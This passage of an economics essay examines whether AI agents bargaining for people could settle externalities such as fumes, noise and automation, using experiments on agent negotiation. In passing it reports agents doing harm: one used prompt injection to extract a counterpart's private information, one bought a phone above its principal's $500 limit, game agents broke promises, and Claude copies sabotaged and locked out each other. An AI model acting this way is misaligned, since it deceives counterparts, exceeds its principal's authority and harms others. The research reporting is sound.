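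DeSantis and colleagues also tested a simpler tax. An owner who refused an offer paid property tax on the amount refused. The tax halved the amounts owners held out for, and 79% of worthwhile projects went ahead, but the overall gains were not significantly larger than without the tax. A government could introduce this version easily, because it wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a sale for every house.

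Krier's second safeguard protects the wider public. When homeowners block new housing, other people face higher rents and longer commutes, and Krier wants any coalition that vetoes a project to reimburse them. The agents of those affected would calculate the loss. Reimbursement addresses a real injustice, but it also changes who holds the right, because a homeowner who must pay to block a project no longer has the right to refuse that Krier started with. And since renters would receive the money, their agents would have an incentive to report a large loss.

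### Overruling a few owners

Other proposals give up the individual veto openly. Michael Heller and Rick Hills, two legal scholars, suggested "land assembly districts" in 2008. The owners in a neighbourhood vote on whether to sell it as a whole, and the majority decides. An owner who dislikes the deal can ask instead for the compensation a court would award if the state took the land. This stops one owner from blocking everybody else, and it gives the neighbours a say they don't have when the state takes their land. But Carol may still end up with less than 30, since courts award the market price and ignore how attached someone is to a home.

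A majority vote also doesn't measure how much people care. If Carol would need 60 instead of 30, the total harm would be 90, more than the 75 the building is worth, so it should not go ahead. Ann and Bob would still vote for it at 22 each. The developer will also adjust his offer to the voting rule. If Carol needs only 30, he must offer 30 each to get everyone's consent, but if two votes are enough he can offer Ann and Bob just over 20 each. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) makes this argument in favour of unanimity. Earlier studies that preferred majority rule had taken the offer as fixed. American law has had a unanimity rule for certain debts since 1939, and a company can restructure them only if every creditor agrees. In a small group, the better offers that a veto brings may be worth an occasional failure to reach a deal.

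The economists Scott Kominers and Glen Weyl propose a rule called Concordance, which does take account of how strongly people feel. In a simplified version, the developer offers Ann, Bob and Carol 22 each, and they report their minimums. The sale goes ahead if these total no more than 66. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the net loss this causes the others. Carol could block the sale by claiming that she needs 40, but it wouldn't be worth it for her. Ann and Bob would lose a combined gain of 14, so she would owe 14 in tax to avoid losing 8 on the sale.

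Ann does owe a tax, because her report changes the decision. Without her, the sale would leave Bob 2 better off and Carol 8 worse off, so it would not go ahead. Ann pays the difference, 6. Passing this money on to Carol would give her a reason to exaggerate her loss, because a larger reported loss means a larger tax for Ann. So Carol receives nothing and still loses 8. Grossman and colleagues write that such rules are efficient but leave some owners with inadequate compensation.

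Neeman would change the default right instead. Residents exaggerate the harm to collect more if they can insist on clean air, and play it down to pay less if the factory can emit as much as it likes. Neeman therefore gives the factory the right to emit up to some level and residents the right to refuse anything above it. A resident then doesn't know whether she will end up selling permission for more fumes or paying for fewer, so she has less to gain from lying in either direction. He proves that in some cases a suitable level makes fully voluntary bargaining efficient, however many people take part. In other cases a mediator must pressure some people into the agreement, but only a little if the level is well chosen.

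This is perhaps the most useful result for Krier, because it leaves separate roles for regulation and bargaining. A city could set a moderate limit on noise or traffic and let agents trade in both directions from there. The city would need a rough idea of the harms and benefits to set the limit, but Neeman shows that where suitable limits exist, a range of them will work. Most of Krier's own examples start from one extreme, where residents can refuse everything.

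Most of these rules deal with holdouts. The usual remedy for free-riding is an assurance contract, in which people pledge money and pay only if the pledges reach a target. Crowdfunding sites work this way, and agents could set up such a contract in seconds. It protects people from paying for a filter that never arrives, but it doesn't stop a household from leaving the pledging to others. In the ten-household example, the contract could require all ten to pledge 4.50. Nobody could then free-ride, because one refusal would cancel the purchase. But the purchase would also fail if a single household valued the filter at only 3, or pretended to, so a household that would have been a free-rider could become a holdout instead.

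### A coalition as one seller

Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents would announce a single "non-negotiable" price, which turns the problem back into a bargain between two parties. If the residents' harms are independent and average 50, their total will almost always be within 2% of 500,000, so the factory can estimate it without asking anyone, an advantage over an ordinary two-party bargain.

But the coalition still doesn't know what the process is worth to the factory, so, like the single resident who suffered 60 and asked for 80, it will ask for more than the harm and miss some worthwhile deals. It is the only seller of permission, so it has no rival to keep its price down.

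The coalition also has to stop its members from leaving, because a factory will pay for the coalition's consent only if that consent binds them. If any member can reject the coalition's price and hold out for more, the factory again has to deal with 10,000 people. Krier writes that the group can speak with one voice "without surrendering property rights," but members who can't reject the price have surrendered their right to refuse, at least for that deal.

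### Data centres on the ballot

American towns have recently had to make decisions of this kind about data centres, and some put the question to voters in November 2026. Opponents commonly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

The votes show what most people in these towns wanted, but not whether the projects were worth more than the harm, because a mildly annoyed resident's vote counted as much as the vote of someone who expected a diesel generator across the road. The votes also don't show what payment residents would have accepted. People in some towns might agree to a project in return for a cheque for every household, while people in others might refuse any sum, like many of the Swiss villagers surveyed about being paid to take a nuclear waste site.

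Agents could privately ask each household in a town what it would want in return for accepting the project, show the developer how the answers varied, and draft an offer that pays more to people closer to the site. Developers already sign community benefits agreements, in which they promise a town money or facilities in return for its support. Payments that varied with the harm would help the people who live beside the generators more than a contribution to the town's budget would.

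However, the complaints don't all come from the same people. Noise and fumes affect the nearest streets, but everyone who uses the same electricity supplier may pay higher bills, including people in towns that had no vote. A deal with the neighbours would leave out the other customers, and including everyone would take so many signatures that only a government or another body with the power to bind its members could make the deal.

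### Agreeing to be outvoted

These rules sometimes force a deal on people, but bans and planning permission also force decisions on people, normally without paying the losers, so this alone isn't enough reason to reject the rules. A ban on the building would spare Carol a loss of 8 but deny Ann, Bob and the developer gains of 23. Under the vote, Carol loses 8 but receives 22. If she lives in the neighbourhood for decades and votes on many projects, she will probably be in the majority more often than not. A household that always suffers more than its neighbours can't count on this, so it would need a larger fixed share or some protection against being outvoted repeatedly.

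The compulsion can be quite mild. The groups that Dannenberg and colleagues studied did well when everyone had to take part in the negotiations, and Dixit and Olson also used a form of coercion to restore efficiency. A city could require every household's agent to attend and report, or could bind absent households to the result. Most people would accept this much more easily than a forced sale of their home, especially when the deal involves only a few pence for a passing truck.

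The timing of consent also matters. Grossman and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which students learned what their plots were worth to them before choosing whether to take part. A sale could go ahead only if all nine opted in. With the five-vote rule, the share of gains captured fell from 98% to 42%, and with the unanimous rule it fell from 45% to 8%. Under the unanimous rule, an honest owner could not lose by opting in, yet enough students stayed out to stop most sales.

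Members of a bargaining club would have to accept its rules before they know which projects will be proposed and who will lose from them. The developer of a new estate could write membership into the deeds, as developers do for many American homeowners' associations. On an existing street, one household can prevent the club from delivering everyone's consent by declining to join, so the street would need a law that lets most residents bind the rest.

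## How well do today's AI agents bargain for people?

AI agents can buy and sell ordinary goods for people with very little supervision, and the best models rarely accept a deal that loses money. They are much worse at identifying what the people they represent want. Most of the evidence comes from trades in goods such as books and bicycles, and only a few experiments resemble bargaining over a harm.

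### A market in an office

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 volunteers in San Francisco each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each received $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in an office chat channel without consulting anybody. Afterwards people brought in the goods they had sold, such as snowboards and ping-pong balls, and handed them over.

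Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The people, goods and instructions were the same in all four runs, so Anthropic could compare what the two models achieved for the same person.

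In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants averaged more than five deals each for ten minutes' work, which is good evidence that AI agents can let people make deals with little effort. Participants rated the fairness of the deals close to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 favours neither side, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were colleagues who had volunteered, and they had little reason to worry that the other side wouldn't deliver the goods.

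The model made a clear difference to the results, but much less to how people felt about them.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Chance of so large a gap if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more | 0.1% |
| Share of listed items sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
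| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher | 38% |

The average price was about $20, so a buyer or seller with the weaker agent lost more than a tenth of the average price. In one case the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, which competing buyers bid up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Anthropic notes that the price comparison covers only completed sales. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of its advantage came from searching rather than haggling.

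Participants with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce. They could see the results of all four runs when they chose. In a real market, the bike's owner would see only the $38, not the $65, and a family that sold its right to clean air through a weak agent would also have no other price to compare with its own.

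The bargaining style that participants asked for seemed to have little effect on prices. Some told their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others wanted them to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." One man asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy, and it did so throughout. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid no less than other buyers. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. With only 69 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of style, but it suggests that the figures people give their agents matter more than the tone they ask for.

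### What an agent learns from a short conversation

One participant's agent correctly guessed which snowboard he would like and bought it for him, not knowing that he already owned the same one.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents know the preferences of the people they bargain for. Employees in six offices each gave away a book and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. Participants also ranked ten books by how much they interested them, and the agents tried to predict the ranking. For any two of the ten books, the agent and the person agreed on which was more interesting 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

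As Anthropic says, this accuracy is surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent choosing between two of these books would still pick the wrong one almost two times in five. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented. Faster or cheaper negotiation would not have supplied that information.

A ranking isn't enough to negotiate the clean air fee, because the agent needs an amount. Suppose the factory's process is worth 50, the fumes cost the resident 60, and she holds the right to clean air. After a short chat, her agent estimates the cost at 40 and sells her consent for 45. Both agents report success, but the factory has gained 5 and the resident has lost 15, leaving them 10 worse off together than without the deal. Had she known about the offer, she could have refused it. If her agent instead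 overestimates the harm at 90, it will turn away a factory whose process is worth 80, and the two parties will lose a surplus of 20.

Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents could cope with such mistakes better than one resident can. Suppose each agent's estimate is typically 30 too high or too low, and the mistakes are unrelated. The mistakes would largely cancel out, and the total would be off by about 3,000 in 500,000, or less than 1%. Mediocre agents could therefore still give the factory a sound price. But if all the agents run on the same model, and that model underestimates what fumes cost people by 10%, the total will be 50,000 too low however many residents join. A correct total also doesn't help a family with an asthmatic child if their own agent has recorded only a mild dislike of traffic.

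An obvious remedy is to ask people more questions, but this takes up their time. If someone's time is worth £12 an hour, a ten-minute interview costs £2. In the delivery truck example, the forty households together wanted that much for letting one truck through. Each household received 5p, so forty trucks would have to pass before its fees matched the cost of its interview. This is a great obstacle for a nuisance that happens twice a year, though not for trucks on a busy street.

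Krier's advocate would learn from the person it represents for years, so five minutes is too short a test of it. More time would surely raise the 61% for books, since people choose books often and leave a record of what they finished. But people seldom choose how much diesel smoke to breathe. Most live with whatever their street has, which tells an agent very little about how much they would want to be paid to accept more.

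### Broken budgets and bad deals

An agent may ignore its principal's spending limit even when told exactly what that limit is. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 2025 by having language models buy and sell consumer goods in simulated negotiations. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* recounts a case in which a buyer had $500 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900. Buyers with weaker agents than the seller's paid around 2% more than they would have if the agents had been evenly matched, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

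The models in that study ranged from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, which did best. Hancheng Cao, a researcher quoted by Fanatical Futurist (2025), cautioned that simulations may not capture the complexity of real negotiations or how real users behave. Newer models also seem to make fewer such mistakes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group in none.

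A simple program can also catch many of these errors by blocking any payment above the principal's limit. It would have stopped the $900 phone purchase, but not the resident's agent from selling for 45, because it could only have checked that price against the agent's own mistaken estimate of 40.

The agents otherwise did well in these negotiations, reaching agreement 98.9% of the time and capturing 95.4% of the possible surplus. They took about three rounds on average, whereas perfectly rational bargainers would have needed little more than one. If each round of delay is expensive, the extra rounds cost between a fifth and a third of the surplus, but 95.4% is the more relevant figure for agents that exchange offers in seconds. The task was easier than the one the factory and the resident face, because only the buyer had private information.

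A lack of bargaining skill no longer seems to be the main obstacle. *PieArena* (2026) set language models against one another in cases from business-school negotiation courses, and also collected 167 sessions between people. GPT-5, a model from 2025, matched or outperformed trained business students. Companies have begun to rely on such skills. Walmart, for example, uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. An ordinary resident who has never negotiated with a factory would probably get better terms by using a current model than on her own, if the model knew what she wanted.

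### Numbers matter more than manners

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents in a competition at MIT. Entrants from more than 40 countries wrote the agents' instructions, and each agent negotiated with many others. Some scenarios involved only a price, while others involved contracts with several terms. The lessons of research on human negotiation still applied, and warmth was an advantage. According to MIT Sloan, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse.

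By contrast, 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Financial Times*, says that agents told to be tough and unsentimental had a small advantage in Project Swap's book market. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately took a book their person liked less so that everybody would get one. All the agents in that market were Claude models, so the tough ones may have met little resistance, whereas agents in the MIT competition had to deal with whatever strangers from 40 countries had written.

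Such generosity would reduce the number of missed deals, and neighbours might welcome it in one another's agents. But a resident bargaining with a factory might not welcome it if her own agent gave up part of her payment so that the factory also did well. Another agent in the competition was less friendly and tried to get its counterpart to reveal private information through prompt injection, which is text written to make another AI system follow hidden instructions.

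These differences in manner look small next to the effect of the numbers in an agent's instructions. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the experimenters told both agents how quickly each side's gains would shrink with every round of delay. Those figures accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the agents split the surplus. The less a side stood to lose by waiting, the more it could hold out for. The company behind the model also mattered. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Across companies, the stronger model didn't always get the better price, although Project Deal might suggest that it does. Alibaba's strongest model was the weakest seller when it faced its rivals.

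In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents' final agreements also depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued. The researchers had agents bargain over several issues at once and told some of them what the other side cared about. Those agents took in the information accurately and early, but it didn't reliably get them a better deal. They often gave the other side something it wanted without getting what mattered most to themselves. When the researchers made the agents state what they wanted in return for each concession, their individual moves looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

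Meeting in the middle could waste a lot of surplus in disputes over externalities. A factory might care mostly about running at night in winter, when its orders peak, while the resident minds the fumes mostly on summer evenings, when her windows are open. The efficient deal lets the factory run on winter nights but not summer ones. Agents that open with "every night" and "no nights" and settle on every other night would miss that deal, even if each had correctly worked out what the other wanted.

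Much of the research on AI bargaining is about which model wins. Yale researchers have analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which does best and why, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). For the Coase theorem, it matters more whether the two sides find the worthwhile deals and keep to them.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

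Some deals require one side to act first and trust the other to act later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies such deals with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of sixteen squares, giving up a chip of the square's colour for each move. Red starts with red chips and Blue with blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every remaining chip, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. The shortest route takes six of a player's sixteen chips, so each player can finish with 70 points.

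On some boards both players need each other's chips, but on the boards most like an externality, Red can reach the goal alone and Blue cannot. Suppose Red would score 70 alone, and Blue needs Red to cover two of Blue's moves. Blue could offer to cover four of Red's moves in return. If the board has a suitable route, Red finishes with 80 and Blue with 60 instead of nothing. Blue is like a resident who must pay a factory to cooperate, and there is plenty of surplus to fund the payment.

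The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two of Meta's Llama 4 models and two of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, each playing against a copy of itself. In the main version, players could promise to pay for each other's moves and then break those promises. On average they broke about a third of these promises, from 1% for Haiku to 94% for the smaller Qwen model. They earned 77% of the highest possible joint score. On the unequal boards, no model found a deal that left both players better off than playing alone.

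The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, specifying which squares each would pay for. Another AI model turned the contract into code that made the payments automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. The joint score rose to 89% of the maximum. On the boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with contracts and 61% without.

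Players with contracts in ordinary language did worse than players with no contracts. An AI judge reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. Both players reached the goal in only 46% of these games. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, and both kinds usually covered too few for the players to finish. But players with ordinary-language contracts proposed only half as many further trades, and they nearly always cited the contract when they turned one down. Parties to an incomplete contract may need a reminder that they can still bargain over what it leaves out.

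On the unequal boards, the coded contracts mostly helped Blue, whose average score rose by 68%, while Red's barely changed. Red could have asked for more in return for its help, but the models tended to settle on an even exchange of squares. Another version came closer to Coase's idea of a side payment by letting players promise each other part of the 20 points for reaching the goal. On the unequal boards, only one player promised points in many of these contracts. When Red made Blue a take-it-or-leave-it offer, Red came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

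Contracts about particular squares stood out for raising joint scores on these boards, although a one-way payment isn't a failure of bargaining. For fumes, that result might favour contracts that switch off the process at agreed hours over contracts that only move money afterwards.

These models are well behind today's best, and most played each board only once. The automatic contracts also depended on the game's software, which tracked every move and every chip. A camera and a prepaid account could provide nearly the same tracking for a delivery truck, but a factory's promise to filter its emissions would be harder to enforce, because it could install the filter and then leave it switched off.

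### When a deal would hurt somebody

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had agents choose between plans that could leave one group worse off. Three copies of a language model each represented one group and tried to get it as many points as possible. One agent proposed a plan and all three voted. If any agent voted no, every group received a fallback amount. All three agents knew what each plan was worth to every group. The game below is one example.

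| Plan | Proposer's group | Group at risk | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |
| Plan that the group at risk asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Plan that the proposer put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |

The group at risk would have lost 9 points, so its agent voted no and everyone got the fallback. The proposer had given up a guaranteed gain of 10 or 16 points for a plan that was bound to fail.

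In 60 games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, the agent at risk always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. The proposer had been told that it needed three yes votes, but it proposed such a plan in only 6 games. When Ali also showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, about the same as the 30 expected from picking at random. The voters did much better. Across both versions, they approved all 37 plans that helped everyone, and the agent at risk vetoed all 83 that would have harmed its group.

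The result is mixed for Krier's developer, who needs every homeowner's consent. The homeowners' agents would probably protect them from a harmful deal, but the developer's agent might keep proposing buildings that at least one homeowner is sure to reject. A stronger model might well avoid such a basic mistake. The same model might also avoid it after a few refusals, but Ali allowed only one proposal per game.

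Ali's agents also couldn't compensate each other, as Coase's argument requires, because they could choose only between fixed plans. In the example, the plan with the highest total harmed one group. If the proposer could have given that group 10 of its own 77 points, the three groups would have received 67, 43 and 71. Every group would have done better than under the fallback, and no other plan would have created a larger surplus. The experiment therefore tests how agents use a veto, but not whether they would think of offering a veto holder compensation for its consent.

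In an earlier set of games using GPT-4.1, Ali compared unanimity with majority rule. When the groups' interests conflicted, the majority passed 15 of 24 proposals, all of which hurt the third group. Under unanimity, 2 of 24 passed, and both helped everyone. Some of the majority's decisions may still have been efficient, if the third group lost less than the other two gained.

Agents sometimes harm one another directly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that they struggle to treat each other as peers with goals of their own. In one experiment, three copies of a Claude model had to convert the same program into three different programming languages, and only one version could run. The copies didn't know about each other at first, so they took the interference for sabotage and began deleting each other's work and locking each other out. With Claude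 Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, according to 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026). The agents bargained an end to the damage, removed their hostile code and apologised, but they asked people to resolve the conflict that had caused it.

### From bicycles to fumes

The results on finding partners, haggling and drafting terms should carry over to externalities fairly well. An agent that can arrange five sales in an office for its owner can probably arrange for a taxi to pay a street's residents for the harm it causes them, but knowing what price to accept is harder.

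A seller and any language model know roughly what a folding bike costs, but an evening without diesel fumes has no similar price. Since opening offers influence agents so strongly, the first number could largely decide the deal. If the factory's agent opens at 10, and the resident's agent can't tell whether the fumes cost her 40 or 80, her agent may settle for 45 and treat it as a good result, even if the fumes cost her 80.

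This problem should shrink with time for trucks. Once trucks have paid to enter a few thousand streets, agents will have going rates to compare, and a household can review last month's earnings and tell its agent that the money wasn't worth it. A city could speed this up by publishing the payments that residents of similar streets have accepted. But a family that sells its consent to a factory for twenty years gets only one chance, and may never find out whether the price was too low.

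Failed talks over pollution also have different consequences from failed sales. Someone who can't sell a snowboard still has it, but if the factory has the right to emit, a resident whose agent walks away still has to breathe the fumes. She also breathes them for as long as the talks last, while the factory can wait. The results on delay in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* suggest that this would give the factory's agent most of the surplus. If the resident has the right to stop the emissions, the factory loses money during the talks. The default right therefore also decides which side is in a hurry. A temporary rule, such as limiting emissions until the talks end, could give both sides a reason to settle.

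The experiments also involved far fewer people per deal than many externalities affect. Project Deal's 69 agents traded in pairs, and Ali's committees had three members. An office like Anthropic's could run a more relevant test quite cheaply. Each employee would have the right to a quiet desk, and colleagues who wanted to make phone calls would have their agents buy permission from everyone within earshot, with real money. A week later, the people who had to listen would be asked whether they would sell at the same price again.

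## Which harms stay out of reach even when negotiation is nearly free?

Even if agents knew exactly what their principals wanted and negotiated at no cost, some worthwhile deals would fail. Somebody has to hold the right being sold, and the parties have to be able to measure the harm and trace it to its source. Each side must be able to check whether the other keeps its promise, and to collect money if it doesn't. The deal also has to include everyone it affects, or it may just move the harm onto somebody else.

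### Disputed rights and hidden harms

Suppose the factory and the resident disagree about who holds the right. The process is worth 100 and the fumes cost her 60, and both expect her to sell her consent for 80 if a court gives her the right. Each is 80% sure of winning. She would end up 20 ahead if she won and 60 behind if she lost, so she expects 4 from going to court. The factory would make 100 if it won and 20 if it lost, so it expects 84. Together they expect 88, but a settlement can give them at most 40 in total. They will go to court unless they expect the case to cost them more than 48 between them.

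AI agents could help by reading the same court rulings and agreeing on the odds. If both sides put her chances of winning at 50%, they expect 40 between them, and any saving in legal fees makes a settlement worthwhile. But if no court has ruled on the question, each agent can find arguments for its own principal.

Measuring the harm is often harder. Krier's case against planners depends on residents' local knowledge. A resident does know better than any official how much a workshop's noise bothers her, but she doesn't know what soot does to her child's lungs. Her agent can read the medical research, but so can a health agency, which may also have hospital records for the whole population.

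Even good research may not show who caused an illness. Suppose 1,000 people in a town would develop lung disease over thirty years anyway, and the fumes from twenty factories make another 200 ill. If nothing distinguishes the patients, each has a one in six chance of being ill because of the fumes, and nobody can say which factory was responsible. The residents' agents could meter every chimney and charge the factories by the tonne. But they would have to base the price on an estimate of the average harm per tonne, which a tax office would also need. Bargaining would then reveal little more about the harm than a tax would.

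### Keeping the other side to its word

Suppose the resident pays the factory to run a filter that costs 45 a year in electricity and upkeep. Once paid, the factory saves 45 a year by switching the filter off. An escrow account can hold her payment until the work is done, but whoever releases the money needs reliable information about whether the filter is running. A sensor in the chimney could provide it, if the factory lets somebody else install and maintain the sensor. Even then, a company can cheat the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled emissions only during them.

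The factory could also put down a deposit that it loses if it cheats. If inspectors would catch it in one year out of ten, the deposit has to be at least 450 to outweigh the 45 it saves by cheating. If better sensors would catch it every other year, 90 is enough. Cheap monitoring would therefore make more deals possible, especially with small companies that can't afford to lock up much money.

Larger deals also need courts, because no contract can cover everything that might happen. For example, the factory may get a new owner, or the resident may sell her house. An ordinary contract usually binds only the people who made it, so a factory owner who buys twenty years of consent needs a right that stays with the land. Otherwise, the factory owner may have to bargain again with the next owner of the house.

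Courts also have to decide when an agent's promise binds its principal. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than any human could understand, and whether that person should be liable for it. He also asks how anyone can know that an agent represents the party it claims to. If a household can cancel a deal by saying that its agent misunderstood, the truck company can't rely on it. If every deal binds the household, it bears the loss from all its agent's mistakes. For human agents, the law already generally binds the principal if the other side could reasonably believe that the agent had authority. An AI agent could carry a certificate that states its spending limit and what it may sell, so that the other side can check its authority before making a deal.

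An agent may also have to work through its principal's account on a platform that doesn't want it there. Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI company. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, an appeals court lifted it in August 2026, finding that Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that the user accesses the site through the agent. The court left its ruling in place in September. The ruling helps agents that act for users, but it concerns only a preliminary injunction and doesn't settle the whole dispute.

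*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares three rules for who should control this kind of access. If the platform decides, users and agent developers invest too little because the platform can shut them out later. If the user decides, developers neglect risks to the platform and to other people. Zhang and Xu prefer a third rule, which protects agents that meet certain conditions, such as keeping auditable records and letting the user withdraw permission, and allows platforms to refuse the rest. The best rule may also depend on the platform. An agent in a shopping account mostly handles its user's own affairs, but an agent in a messaging account reads other people's messages without their consent, which is itself an externality.

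### Harms that nobody could pay for

Suppose a company worth £1 million runs a chemical warehouse that has a 1% chance each year of exploding and doing £100 million of harm. The average harm is £1 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so the risk of paying compensation costs it only £10,000 a year. A sprinkler system that costs £100,000 a year and halves the chance of an explosion would spare the neighbours £500,000 a year on average. It would save the company only £5,000 a year, so the company won't install it.

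The neighbours could solve this by bargaining before an accident. If they hold the right to refuse the warehouse, they can demand sprinklers, or insurance that covers the full £100 million. An insurer would charge at least £1 million a year without sprinklers and £500,000 with them, so the company would install them. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the tanks, which the neighbours' agents may be unable to do. But this works only if the neighbours know that the warehouse is dangerous, and the company has an incentive to play down the danger.

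Insurance stops working when the harm is larger than any insurer can pay. A laboratory accident that started a pandemic could harm people in every country, and no escrow account could hold enough to compensate them. Krier leaves such risks to the state. He argues that it must forbid agents to help with a "recipe for ruin", such as a simple method of making a devastating pathogen, whatever anyone offers to pay. He is right, but he doesn't say exactly where such prohibitions should begin. The warehouse, for example, is far more dangerous than a diesel truck but far less dangerous than a pathogen. One workable test is whether somebody with enough money will insure the full harm. If nobody will, a price agreed between the parties leaves part of the cost with people who can never be compensated for it.

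### Absent people and unbound governments

A deal can be good for everyone who signs it and still be inefficient. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, a seller and its customer agree on an inefficient contract that keeps a new competitor out of the market. The competitor can't make them an offer. In a case like this, agents could help by finding the competitor and bringing it into the negotiation.

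No agent can consult people who haven't been born. If the Swiss villagers had accepted yearly payments to host the nuclear waste site, they would have received the money, while people living there centuries later would have borne part of the risk. A trustee could bargain for those later residents, but somebody alive today would have to write the trustee's instructions, including how much a distant harm should count. If future harm counts for 1% less with each year of delay, £1 million of harm in a hundred years is worth about £370,000 today. At 3%, it is worth about £52,000. The choice of rate largely determines the price, and it is a political decision even if a negotiation follows.

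The trustee could invest the payment for the people who will need it, but a later government could spend the fund. Acemoglu (2002) describes this kind of problem in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* If the Coase theorem applied to politics, a ruler and the people harmed by a bad policy would agree on a better one and share the gain. Acemoglu argues that inefficient policies survive because no outside body can force those in power to keep their promises. The same problem affects ordinary deals about fumes. A factory will offer less for twenty years of consent if it fears that the next council will ban the process.

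Krier replies that public records of agents' deals would make it harder for a government to take what it has promised to leave alone, and that automated audits could expose corruption. These measures might deter a government that worries about elections or courts, but they would do little against one that controls both. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) reports a laboratory test in which only large improvements in people's ability to commit significantly raised the surplus. If governments behave similarly, a small increase in transparency may have almost no effect.

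Holcombe (2018) explains bad policies differently, in a way that is more favourable to Krier. He argues that high transaction costs keep the people harmed by such policies out of the political bargaining. Agents could organise those people easily, but the government could still break its promise afterwards.

### Bargaining over automation

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas examine whether workers with AI agents could bargain away excessive automation. In their illustrative example, scaled to a wage of 100, seven equal firms sell the same product. AI can do a job for 30, saving 70 before the cost of handing the job over. That cost rises steadily from zero for the first job to 100 for the last, because each further job is harder to hand over. A laid-off worker recovers 30 of the lost wage. She would have spent half of the other 70 on this industry's product, so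 each layoff costs the industry 35 in sales.

The seven firms share the market equally, so a firm that lays off a worker loses only 5 in sales, while its six rivals together lose 30. Each firm keeps automating until the next job would cost 65 to automate, which happens when it has automated 65% of its jobs. The firms would make the most money together if each automated 35%.

The rivals' owners lose the 30, so a firm's own workers can't demand compensation for it. The rivals' workers keep their wages, so they have no claim either. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore conclude that negotiated severance pay narrows the gap but closes it only if it replaces all the lost income, which they think bargaining is unlikely to achieve.

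That conclusion depends on who holds the default right. A worker who could refuse to be replaced would ask for at least the 70 she expects to lose. If fully compensated, she would keep spending as before, so the rivals would lose nothing either. In this example, her price would use up the whole saving, and the firms would automate no jobs. If she expected to recover 60 of her wage elsewhere, she would accept 40, and the firms would automate 30% of their jobs. In the model, workers with a veto could correct the externality without any deal between firms. But most employers can now lay workers off without their consent.

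The firms could also make a deal with each other. If M of the N firms form a coalition to maximise their joint profit, they take into account M/N of the lost sales. They still automate too much, by 35 × (1 − M/N) percentage points, compared with 35 points for firms that ignore the lost sales entirely. The table shows gains per job compared with no automation.

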